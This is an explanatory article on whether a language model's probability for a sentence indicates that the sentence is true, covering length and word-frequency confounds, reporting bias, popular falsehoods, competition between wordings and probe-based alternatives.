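# Is the probability a language model gives a sentence a reliable sign that the sentence is true?

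## What is the probability of a sentence, and how could it be used to judge truth?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which their developers train on enormous collections of writing to predict what comes next. Such a model can give a probability to any sentence, true or false, including sentences nobody has ever written. This probability drops when a sentence gets longer or its words get rarer, regardless of whether the sentence is true, which makes it harder to use as a test of truth. Still, much of the training data states facts about the world, so it is reasonable to expect true sentences to be more probable than false ones. If they reliably were, people could use the probability, which the model computes anyway, to detect false statements without looking anything up.

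### From tokens to a sentence probability

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, use the example "Mike Trout plays for the", which splits into five tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, which update each list with information from the tokens before it. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. "Angels" should get a high probability here, since Trout plays baseball for the Los Angeles Angels. In *Large Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33.

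To write text, the program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end and repeats. To score a sentence that already exists, it runs through the sentence and notes, at each position, how much probability the model had put on the token that does in fact come next. The chain rule of probability then gives the probability of the whole sentence *s*, made up of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, as the product of these numbers:

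P(*s*) = P(*t*₁) × P(*t*₂ | *t*₁) × P(*t*₃ | *t*₁, *t*₂) × … × P(*t*ₙ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Products of many small numbers soon become too small for a computer to store, so in practice everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log P(*s*) = Σ log P(*t*ₖ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ₋₁)

This sum is the log-probability of the sentence. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

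Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, calculate the probability of a four-word sentence, "I want English food", using counts from questions that people asked a restaurant guide in Berkeley, California. Their model predicts each word from only the one before it, whereas a large language model uses all the preceding text, but the arithmetic is the same. The end of the sentence counts as a fifth step. The logarithms in the right-hand column are calculated from their figures.

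| Step | Probability | Log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| "I" at the start | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| "want" after "I" | 0.33 | −1.11 |
| "English" after "want" | 0.0011 | −6.81 |
| "food" after "English" | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| end after "food" | 0.68 | −0.39 |
| Whole sentence | 0.000031 | −10.39 |

About two thirds of the total comes from the word "English". Replacing it with "Chinese" raises the probability to 0.00019, roughly six times as high. It is higher because people in Berkeley asked for Chinese food more often, which has no bearing on whether either sentence is true.

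Each added token either lowers the total log-probability or leaves it unchanged, because no probability is greater than 1 and so no logarithm in the sum is greater than zero. A common way to correct for length is to use perplexity. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a page of software documentation, defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For "I want English food" the average is 10.39 / 5 = 2.08 nats, which gives a perplexity of about 8. On average, the model was as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Low perplexity means that the text is expected. Because perplexity uses an average, a long sentence and a short one can have the same perplexity even though their probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude.

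### Testing the score against the truth

To test whether a score indicates truth, researchers collect sentences already known to be true or false and check whether the true ones score higher. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Three true sentences and two false ones make six pairs, and if the true sentence scores higher in five of them, the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

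AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that it does not measure calibration, which is whether things given a 70% chance turn out to be true 70% of the time. A score can therefore rank sentences quite well even if its values are useless as probabilities of truth.

A good AUROC can also come from differences unrelated to truth. Suppose the false sentences in a collection are longer than the true ones. Probability will then separate the two groups even if the model has learned no facts, because longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities. Length is a confound here, meaning a property that changes the score but has no bearing on whether the sentence is true. Word frequency is another. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*,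 compare "He went to the store" with "Cordelia went to the store". Any good model will give the first sentence a higher probability because "he" is far more common in English texts than "Cordelia", though both sentences are grammatical and either could be true.

The standard defence is to compare a matched pair, which many papers call a minimal pair. One sentence is true, the other is false, and they differ as little as possible in other ways. An example is "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". This pair comes from the method Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used to build a collection of 6,084 true and false statements in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. The chain rule shows why matching helps. Up to the number, the two sentences have identical tokens with identical probabilities, which cancel when one log-probability is subtracted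 from the other. The difference therefore depends only on the probabilities of "1" and "34" and of any tokens that follow. The comparison is still slightly imperfect, since "1" is more common than "34" in most text.

### Three uses of the same number

Discussions of whether probability "works" often run together three jobs, and a score might do well at one of them and badly at another.

One way to judge truth by probability is to collect statements on many subjects, choose a single threshold, and label every statement above it true. For example, "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" and "The Earth's tides are primarily caused by the gravitational pull of the moon", both true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection, would have to clear the same threshold, although the first is short with unusual names and the second is more than twice as long. This method doesn't control for any of the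 confounds, such as length and unusual names, that affect a sentence's probability regardless of whether it is true.

**Choosing between two matched sentences.** This method takes the more probable sentence as true, however small the difference, so it needs no cut-off. But somebody has to supply the alternative, and a person who wants to check a single claim may not have one.

We can score a model's own answer to a question by the probability the model gives the answer's tokens, given the question. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model asked "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?" may produce "Charles" and then "Darwin". The score leaves out the probability of the question's wording. But the model normally chose its answer because it was probable, so we would be using probability to judge answers that were already selected for being probable. The answer's wording also affects the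 score. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" answer the same question equally well, and Kadavath and colleagues note that such paraphrases make it hard to get a calibrated confidence from the probability of any one of them.

There is good evidence from research on grammar that it matters whether probability is used to sort a pool of sentences or to choose between two matched ones. Hu and colleagues tested whether probability separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B. When they pooled English sentences without regard to pairs, the AUROC never exceeded 0.75, even for scores corrected for length or word frequency. When they compared sentences within matched pairs, the grammatical one received the higher probability about 80% of the time. The two figures are on the same scale because both measure how often a grammatical sentence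 outscores an ungrammatical one, but the AUROC compares sentences across the whole pool, while the second figure compares each sentence only with its match.

They explain that a sentence's probability depends on both its grammar and how likely anyone is to express its message. The two sentences in a well-made pair express the same message, so only their grammar can make their probabilities differ.

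Applying this to truth unchanged would be rash. A grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical version of it can share a message, but a true sentence and a false one cannot. Even a closely matched pair will therefore differ in how likely people are to say each sentence. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this problem. It found conditions under which every model tested did worse than chance at giving unlikely events a higher probability than impossible ones, for instance by rating a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" as more probable than one from "the explorer". A brake cannot write a ticket, but the word "brake" is associated with cars.

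### Probable sentences and probably true sentences

The probability of a sentence and the probability that it is true are different quantities, because they are divided among different sets of options. The probabilities of all possible sentences have to add up to 1, so each sentence gets a tiny share, even if it states a well-established fact. The probability of being true is divided between only two options for each sentence, true and false. An uncontroversial fact can therefore have a sentence probability of one in ten billion and a probability of truth close to 1.

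Bayes' rule connects the two, and Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, use it to take them apart:

P(true | *s*) = P(*s* | true) × P(true) / P(*s*)

Here P(*s* | true) is the probability of meeting this exact sentence among true statements, and P(true) is the share of statements that are true to begin with. The sentence probability P(*s*) appears only in the denominator, where it is the sum of a part from true statements and a part from false ones:

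P(*s*) = P(*s* | true) × P(true) + P(*s* | false) × P(false)

Whether *s* is likely to be true depends on the ratio of the two parts. P(*s*) gives only their total.

One sentence can be much more probable than another yet less likely to be true. Suppose half of all statements are true. Sentence A has probability 10⁻¹² among true statements and 10⁻¹⁴ among false ones. Sentence B, a popular myth in short, common words, has probability 10⁻⁸ among true statements and 10⁻⁷ among false ones. B is then about a hundred thousand times as probable as A, but A has a 99% chance of being true and B only 9%. Sentence probability works as a sign of truth only if sentences with a higher total probability also have a higher ratio of probability among true statements to probability among false ones, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee this.

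Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, makes a similar distinction for professional uses such as medicine. In one of his illustrations, a model gives a probability of 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation", two phrases with the same meaning. Rewording the prompt without changing its information might change these to 0.20 and 0.40. The total for "urgent" would still be 0.60, although the probability of each phrase would have changed considerably. The 0.60 is still a probability of words, and Dixon insists on checking it against known cases before anyone reads it as the chance that the patient's condition is urgent.

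Another of the model's output probabilities bears more directly on whether a sentence is true. Kadavath and colleagues showed a model a question with a proposed answer, offered it the options "True" and "False", and measured the probability it gave to "True". They call this P(True), and later work applies it to plain statements as well. P(True) is the probability of a one-word verdict on the sentence rather than of the sentence itself, so a longer sentence does not mean multiplying more probabilities together.

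P(True) also has weaknesses. It depends on the wording of the prompt and on how well the model handles this kind of question, and some models lean towards one of the labels. Azaria and Mitchell found that Facebook's OPT-6.7b tended to favour "true", so they had to divide by the probability of "false" to get a useful score. Srey and colleagues compared the scores on roughly 6,000 English statements on six topics. Sentence log-probability reached an AUROC of 0.725 and perplexity 0.724. P(True) reached 0.618 when they used the raw probability and 0.744 when they normalised "True" against "False". Asking the model directly therefore doesn't always work better than using sentence probability, and how the answer is scored can matter more than the decision to ask.

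### The rival method, and the claim to be tested

All these scores come from the model's output. An internal-state classifier, often called a probe, uses the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers its layers produce as it processes a sentence. Researchers run labelled true and false statements through the model and save the activations from one layer, usually at the last token, because only that position has received information from the whole sentence. They then train a second, much smaller model to predict the label from these numbers. Its output is a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as the probability that the statement is true. As Levinstein and Herrmann stress, the probe never receives the text, so whatever it uses to predict the label must be present in the activations, though it may be something other than truth.

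Azaria and Mitchell built a classifier of this kind and argue that it is a more reliable guide to truth than sentence probability. They expect some relationship between the truth of a sentence and the probability a well-trained model gives it, but that probability also depends heavily on token frequency and sentence length. They therefore call it "only a weak signal" of truth, which at the very least needs normalising before it becomes useful. They add that it may help to decide which of two similar sentences is true but cannot settle by itself whether a given sentence is, so their objection is to applying one threshold to unrelated sentences. Their direct evidence that length and wording distort the score is a short table of example sentences.

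## Why would true sentences be more probable, and when are they not?

People get a lot of facts right when they write. For example, someone who writes "The atomic number of hydrogen is" will usually write "1" next. A model that has learned this predicts the next token better than one that hasn't, so training moves probability towards the true ending, just as it does towards correct spelling.

But models are trained to predict what people write. Suppose 95% of writers give the right number and 5% give one particular wrong number. The training penalty is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that comes next. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two numbers has an average penalty of 0.69 nats. A model that matches the writers, with 0.95 on the right number and 0.05 on the wrong one, has the lowest possible penalty, 0.20. A model that puts 99.99%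 on the right number and the rest on the wrong one has a penalty of 0.46, because the penalty is large whenever a writer makes the mistake. Training therefore favours learning how often people get the facts wrong as much as it favours learning the facts.

Where most writers are right, true statements still appear more often than false ones. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, looked at the output of Knext, a program that extracts general claims from books, news, blogs and Wikipedia. Knext found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth, so the true claim was only about 2.6 times as common.

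### The message and its wording

The split between grammar and message that Hu and colleagues use can be adapted to show where truth comes in. They add up all the ways in which a string *s* could have come about:

P(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *m*, *g*) × P(*g* | *m*) × P(*m*)

Here *m* is the message, *g* records whether the writer followed the grammar, and P(*m*) is how likely anyone is to express that message at all. To keep the mathematics simple, they treat the choice of wording as part of the message, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as two messages. For questions of truth it makes more sense to treat them as one, since they are true in exactly the same circumstances. If *m* stands for the meaning alone, and we set aside grammatical errors and ambiguous sentences, the formula shrinks to

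P(*s*) = P(*m*) × P(*s* | *m*)

The second factor is the probability of this wording given the message. Rewording a claim doesn't change whether it is true, so if truth itself raises a sentence's probability, it must do so through P(*m*). It does so only to the extent that people express true messages more often than false ones.

The probability of a sentence's message, or of its wording given that message, can outweigh the property we want to measure. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave a lower probability to "The moons emerge", which is grammatical, than to "The moon emerge", which isn't. They attributed this to the message, since people on Earth mostly write about one moon. Wording can also outweigh truth. Suppose people express a true message ten times as often as a false one, but the true sentence's wording is a hundred times less likely given its message than the false sentence's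 wording is given its own. The true sentence gains 2.3 nats from its message but loses 4.6 from its wording, so it is a tenth as probable as the false one.

### The obvious goes unsaid

People have many reasons for saying something besides its being true, such as that the listener doesn't know it yet. Gordon and Van Durme call the gap between how things are and how often people write about them "reporting bias", and they measured it in roughly a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" is about fifteen times as common as "was on time". Phrases such as "my head" and "her head" outnumber the same phrases with "gallbladder" by about a thousand to one, although nearly everybody has both.

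Their explanation starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's view that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so people rarely mention that a man has two legs. People also prefer topics that others find interesting, which is why plane crashes get more than twice as many mentions as motorcycle crashes in the same text, even though motorcycles crash hundreds of times as often per mile travelled.

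Ranking an obvious truth too low does harm when it is compared with a falsehood that people do state. It does no harm to rank "people murder" above "people breathe", since both are true. But "people have gallbladders" is about as certain as a sentence can be, and it has a very low P(*m*), so a falsehood that people state more often could rank above it.

Reporting bias can also make a wrong answer more probable than the right one. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, point out that "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. When they gave RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, a sentence to complete about the usual colour of bananas, it ranked "green" highest.

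Larger models did much better. For objects with one typical colour, counting phrases in books gave the right colour 43.9% of the time, and none of three small models beat that. The largest version of GPT-3 reached 82.3% after seeing five examples. So a model can learn an object's typical colour from text even though writers seldom state it. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned how writers use words like "most", since someone who mentions a green banana is unlikely to add that most bananas are green. That would help a model choose between "Most bananas are yellow" and "Most bananas are green". But people still have no reason to write either sentence, so the true one remains at a disadvantage against unrelated sentences.

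More data won't remove the bias by itself, because the people who write it have the same habits. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, show this for models trained on images and captions. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in one huge web collection describe where things are relative to each other. Larger models and more captions didn't make up for this by default, but asking annotators specifically for the missing information helped. This is only indirect evidence about models trained on text alone, and the colour results show that scale can overcome some of the bias in those models.

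### Falsehoods that people repeat

Some false claims are popular, and a language model may give them as answers because they are likely in its training text. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call such answers imitative falsehoods, and built *TruthfulQA* to test for them with 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. They first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest GPT-3, and removed those it consistently got right. This left 437 questions, and they then wrote 380 more of the same kind without testing them on the model.

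The best combination of model and prompt that Lin and colleagues tested answered 58% of their questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Within each family of models, the larger ones were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 produced an uninformative remark about glass, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. We should expect this if larger models fit their training text more closely and that text is full of superstitions.

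The grading exaggerates the trend somewhat, since "No comment" counts as truthful and the smaller models gave less informative answers. A multiple-choice version avoids this problem and comes closer to a test of sentence probability. Lin and colleagues computed the probability each model gave to several true and false answers, given the question, and took the share of the total that fell on the true ones. No model did significantly better than guessing, and the larger models again did worse. But when they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and had the models write their own answers, the larger models were more truthful than the smaller ones. Size seems to have helped with plain facts even though it hurt on questions about popular myths.

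These results show that a model can give a popular falsehood a higher probability than the truth. We can't tell from them how often this happens with ordinary statements, because Lin and colleagues chose the questions to produce failures.

Lin and colleagues later added results for newer systems such as InstructGPT and WebGPT, which scored higher than earlier models but still well below humans. In 2025 Evans, Chua and Lin, in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, described the decline with size in the past tense, as a pattern in models like GPT-3 when the test first came out. The newer systems' higher scores are only weak evidence that predicting text favours truth, because developers had trained InstructGPT and WebGPT further on human feedback. Lin and colleagues had recommended training models to do something other than imitate web text.

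Another flaw in the test was that its true and false answers differed in style. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues responded with a two-choice version. Models scored much the same on both versions, so they concluded that the earlier results were probably valid. But the answers in the new version still differ in style. *Judging by the Cover* describes a classifier that separates the true answers from the false ones, again without the questions, using six surface features such as word count, hedging and whether the answer opens with a negation. Wording also affects how likely a model finds an answer, so some of the poor multiple-choice scores of 2021 may have come from P(*s* | *m*) and not from the popularity of the myths.

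A sentence can also become false after people have written it thousands of times. Gordon and Van Durme, writing while Barack Obama was president, noted that many texts still named George Bush as president of the United States.

### Fiction and quotation

A lot of text isn't meant to describe the real world. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 about vampires, it advised inviting them in and staking them. When they asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, it gave the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his stories.

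Quotation has a similar effect. Writers usually have to state a claim to deny it, so an article that debunks a myth makes the myth's wording more common. Gordon and Van Durme mention that Knext can pick up false claims both from fantasy and by missing that a source was denying something.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, give a formula that covers these cases. They treat the probability of a text as an average over everyone who might have written it:

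P(*s*) = Σ P(*w*) × P(*s* | *w*)

Here *w* is the state of the world as the writer believes it to be. Their example is "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago." The legendary Viking Ragnar Loðbrók, in whose voice a medieval poet wrote it, would be likely to say this, but someone reviewing a coffee maker on Reddit would be unlikely to. P(*s*) combines both cases, and the training data doesn't label *w*.

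Context can shift the mixture of writing that a model's probabilities reflect. After a page of an encyclopedia, a model should give more weight to what encyclopedias contain. The 58% on TruthfulQA came from a prompt that encouraged GPT-3 to be truthful, and it scored lower with other prompts. A sentence scored on its own has no such context, so its probability reflects fiction and crank writing along with everything else in the training data.

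### One fact, many wordings

A false sentence can be more probable than a true one even if people state the true message more often, because a model assigns probability to strings and one message may be worded in dozens of ways. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. Given the options "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 put more probability on "USA". When they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", it put more on "Canada", although the two names for the right answer mean the same thing and differ only in how often people use them.

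A right answer can be less probable than a wrong one even when its wording is common. Imagine a model that puts 60% of its probability on the right answer, split evenly over six common wordings, and 15% on a wrong answer that has only one wording. Each right wording gets 10%, so the wrong answer is more probable than any of them, although the right answer is four times as probable overall. Adding up the probabilities of all the right wordings would fix this, but nobody can list them all. Holtzman and colleagues instead propose dividing an answer's probability given the question by its probability without the question.

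Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition between wordings cannot change a model's choice. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for every other string. Even if all of it went to synonyms of "puddle", "whirlpool bath" would still be more probable. The researchers found that when the prompt listed the options and included two worked examples, competition could have changed the choice in at most 5% of cases for models trained to follow instructions. But putting more probability on the listed options didn't always make models more accurate, and it made some less accurate, so competition can't explain every wrong choice. Listing the options also isn't possible when someone scores a free-standing sentence, because there is no set of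 allowed wordings to show the model. The sentence then competes with all its paraphrases.

### What could be recovered from perfect probabilities

Despite these failures, the probabilities can still carry information about meaning. Merrill and colleagues proved that, given certain assumptions about speakers, an ideal model's probabilities are enough to work out whether one sentence entails another, that is, whether the second is true whenever the first is.

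In the simplest case, speakers choose at random from all the sentences they believe, with each equally likely. Sentence *x* then entails sentence *y* exactly when P(*xy*) = P(*xx*), meaning that a speaker who has just said *x* is as likely to say *y* next as to repeat *x*. Let *x* be "John has at least two cats" and *y* be "John has a cat". Everyone who believes *x* also believes *y*, so "*x*, *y*" and "*x*, *x*" are equally common. But *y* does not entail *x*, because some speakers believe that John has exactly one cat. They may say "*y*, *y*" but never "*y*, *x*", so "*y*, *x*" is less common.

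Real people don't choose at random, so the main theorem uses a more lifelike speaker, based on Grice. This speaker is more likely to produce a text the more it informs the listener, and less likely to produce it the more it costs, for instance in length. For such speakers, *x* entails *y* exactly when

P(*xy*) / P(*x*$) = P(*yy*) / P(*y*$)

where $ marks the end of the text. Each side compares saying *y* with stopping. If *y* is as redundant after *x* as it is after itself, then *x* must already have conveyed it.

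The proof assumes that speakers say only what they believe, try to be informative and brief, and gain nothing by telling listeners things they already know. It doesn't assume that the speakers' beliefs are correct. A community that sincerely believed broken mirrors bring bad luck would meet these conditions as well as physicists would. The theorem therefore shows that we can recover how sentences relate to each other, but not which sentences are true.

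The formula is also hard to apply in practice. Merrill and colleagues estimate that counting sentences in a corpus would work for four-word sentences if the corpus had about ten billion sentences, roughly what GPT-3 was trained on. Ten-word sentences would take about ten million times as many. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the formula needs P(*yy*), the probability of the same sentence twice in a row. People seldom write that, so training does little to make a model's estimate of it accurate.

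Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on Llama 2 and other real models. It separated entailed sentences from the rest better than chance on all the general collections of sentence pairs they used, but in the opposite direction from what the theorem predicts. Entailed sentences were more probable than the others.

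The researchers suspect that the assumption about redundancy is wrong. In six kinds of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five sentences before them, whereas speakers who always avoid redundancy should produce such a sentence at most about once in 100,000. People repeat themselves for emphasis, and they finish an argument by stating its conclusion. The researchers acknowledge that errors in the models' estimates could also have reversed the result. Either way, a reasonable theory of why people say what they say gave the opposite of the right answer here, and inferring meaning from probabilities requires a correct theory.

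A perfect model of text would have no estimation errors, but it would still give each sentence the probability with which people write it, whether or not the sentence is true. Knext's counts, which group together different wordings of the same claim, give a rough idea of what such a model would have to reproduce. Knext found the claim that the Earth goes around the Sun more often than the false claim that the Sun goes around the Earth. But it found that false claim 126 times, and the true claim that a person may be on time only 14 times. A model that gave the true claim the higher probability in this second comparison would be a worse model of the text.

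## Why does probability fall with length and with rare words?

Even a perfect model of text would give most long sentences a lower probability than most short ones, because there are many more long sentences to share the total probability. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) points out that a vocabulary of 32,000 words allows more strings of up to twenty words than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most of those strings are gibberish, but the number of sensible sentences also grows quickly with length.

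### The cost of each token

Each added token, however predictable, lowers the log-probability a neural language model gives a sentence, because the function that turns the model's scores into probabilities never gives any token a probability of exactly 1.

To see how fast the total falls, we can use surprisal, which is the negative log-probability of a token. Let *h*(*s*) be the average surprisal of the *n* tokens in a sentence *s*. Then, by definition,

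log P(*s*) = −*n* × *h*(*s*)

If average surprisal varies much less between sentences than length does, we can replace *h*(*s*) with a typical value *h*:

log P(*s*) ≈ −*n* × *h*

A graph of log-probability against length is then roughly a straight line sloping downwards, and each token costs about *h* nats.

We can get typical values of *h* from perplexity, whose logarithm is the average surprisal. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, report perplexities on human-written text of 19.4 for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 11.4 for the largest, or 2.97 and 2.43 nats per token. At these values, a ten-token sentence would have a log-probability of about −24 to −30, and a twenty-token sentence about −49 to −59. Ehara (2026), in *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal*, puts the average surprisal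 of an English word at 7.31 nats if we predict it from its frequency alone, which is a probability of about 1 in 1,500. Context reduces this surprisal by roughly half or more, even allowing for words that take up several tokens.

These reductions in probability are large compared with any advantage a sentence is likely to get from being true. A true sentence gains 2.3 nats when its message is ten times as common as a false one, and one extra token of average surprisal is enough to cancel that gain. Adding "about once a month" to "The Moon orbits the Earth" keeps the sentence true, but at the average rate those four words lower its log probability by 10 to 12 nats, which makes it at least 15,000 times less probable.

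### Why the slope isn't constant

The straight line is only approximate, because some tokens lower the probability far more than others. Tokens at the start of a text tend to lower it more than later ones, because the model has less context to predict them from. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* that longer outputs from Llama 3.1 8B had a lower total probability but also a lower average surprisal per token.

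Names and numbers make probability fall unevenly with length because they often split into several tokens. *MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Hamlet is written by William Shakespeare" and notes that the tokens of the name depend on each other. After "Hamlet is written by William", almost nothing except "Shakespeare" could follow, so the surname barely lowers the sentence's log probability. An obscure person's surname could lower it by ten nats or more.

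Digits can lower a sentence's probability considerably because one digit may not help predict the next. Suppose a model has learned that a certain bridge opened in the nineteenth century but has no information about which year, and that its tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) treats each digit as a separate token. The model then gives "18" a high probability but gives each of the last two digits a probability of 1 in 10, which lowers the sentence's log probability by 2.3 nats per digit. The total is 4.6 nats lower than if the model had learned the year, although the sentence is equally true either way.

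### Translation systems that output nothing

Machine translation clearly showed the bias towards short text. A neural translation system gives a probability to every possible translation of a source sentence, and a program then searches for the most probable one. There are too many translations to check, so the program usually uses beam search, which builds translations token by token and keeps only the most probable few at each step. The number it keeps is the beam width. A wider beam finds translations with higher probability, so we would expect them to be better.

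Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, found that translations became shorter when the beam search kept more candidates. With a beam of 10, their Russian–English system produced translations 0.90 times as long as the human ones. With a beam of 1,000, the ratio fell to 0.31 and 37.3% of the translations were empty. The system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 24.9 to 3.7.

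Their example is a sentence whose correct translation, "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing", has twelve tokens in their system. The empty translation is a single stop token with a log-probability of −10.1, a chance of only about 1 in 24,000. For the correct translation to be more probable, its twelve tokens and stop token must lose less than 0.78 nats each on average. Its total was already below −10.1 by the third step. A narrow beam happens to avoid this problem. The empty translation ranked 622nd at the first step, so a beam of 10 drops it before the longer translations become less probable than it is.

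Stahlberg and Byrne found the single most probable translation of each of 2,169 English sentences into German. This is possible because adding tokens can only lower the score, so the program can abandon any partial translation once it scores below the best complete one. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and for almost all of those with more than 40 tokens. With a larger, highly optimised system, the figure was 25.8%.

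They also tried ruling out translations less than a quarter as long as the source. The most probable translations were then often just over this limit. When they instead fixed the length to that of the human translation, the most probable translations had a BLEU score of 37.9, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search on the same sentences. Probability was therefore a reasonable guide to quality among translations of the same length, but a very poor one across different lengths.

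Murray and Chiang point to a flaw in models that generate text one token at a time. If such a model overestimates the chance of stopping early, nothing later in the sentence can correct the error. But Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that the most probable output can be bad even if the model has no errors. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but some training examples instead contain one of ten equally common bad outputs. Each good translation is more probable than each bad output as long as less than a third of the examples are bad. If the task is instead to write a scientific abstract, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good ones, each is so improbable that a bad output becomes the most probable when only 8 in 10³⁰ examples are bad.

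Their measurements fit this account. In their Chinese–English system, the probability of an empty translation fell as source sentences got longer, but not as fast as it would need to. They also found that the most probable response of LLaMA-7B, a base model, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For two versions that other developers had trained further to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. When the base model's most probable response was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer.

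Someone who checks facts with sentence probability won't be considering an empty sentence, so the failures should be less extreme. But a short false statement has the same kind of advantage over a long true one, and a better model won't necessarily remove it.

### Splitting a word's probability in two

Rare words lower the probability for a different reason. Take a word *w* in a context *c*. If we multiply and divide P(*w* | *c*) by P(*w*), the word's overall frequency in text, and take logarithms, we get

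log P(*w* | *c*) = log P(*w*) + log [P(*w* | *c*) / P(*w*)]

The frequency term, log P(*w*), is the same in every sentence, true or false. The rest is the context term, which measures how much the context raises or lowers the word's probability. Only the context term can reflect any information the context contains about the world, though it also reflects grammar, topic and stock phrases.

Imagine two models that complete "The capital of Aruba is". Suppose that the right answer, "Oranjestad", makes up one in 100 million words of text and "London" makes up one in 10,000. The well-informed model gives "Oranjestad" a probability of 0.5, and the poorly informed one gives it 0.00001. Both give "London" 0.001. These numbers are invented.

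| Model | Ending | Frequency term | Context term | Log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | Oranjestad | −18.4 | +17.7 | −0.7 |
| Well informed | London | −9.2 | +2.3 | −6.9 |
| Poorly informed | Oranjestad | −18.4 | +6.9 | −11.5 |
| Poorly informed | London | −9.2 | +2.3 | −6.9 |

The poorly informed model has still learned something, since the context makes the right answer, "Oranjestad", 1,000 times more probable than usual and "London" only ten times more probable. But "London" appears so much more often in text that the model gives it 100 times the probability of "Oranjestad".

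Adding up the frequency terms of all the words in a sentence gives the log-probability of drawing those words at random according to how common they are. By Ehara's figure, this total falls by 7.31 nats per word on average, so it depends on length as well as rarity. It doesn't depend on word order, so "The Earth orbits the Sun" and "The Sun orbits the Earth" have the same total, and any difference in their probability must come from context. This is why some corrections subtract the frequency total from the score.

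### How models store word frequency

Researchers have found several places where models store word frequencies. Kobayashi and colleagues studied the prediction head, the last part of the network, which turns the output of the final layer into a probability for every token. In GPT-2 and the older model BERT, the head adds the same list of numbers whatever the text, which raises the probability of common words and lowers that of rare ones.

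When they removed the list from the smallest GPT-2, the model's average predictions moved away from the word frequencies of its training text. The gap between the two, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 means identical), rose from 0.14 to 0.83, and perplexity rose from 19.4 to 65.9. In the largest GPT-2, the gap rose only to 0.17 and perplexity only from 11.4 to 12.1. The largest model's predictions still matched word frequencies closely without the list, so other parts of the network must also carry this information.

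Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found individual neurons that raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. In Pythia 410M, a small model with public training data, they also found that the less certain a prediction was, the closer it came to plain word frequency. One neuron they studied closely makes common tokens less probable when active, which brings the predictions closer to the real frequencies. They conclude that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies.

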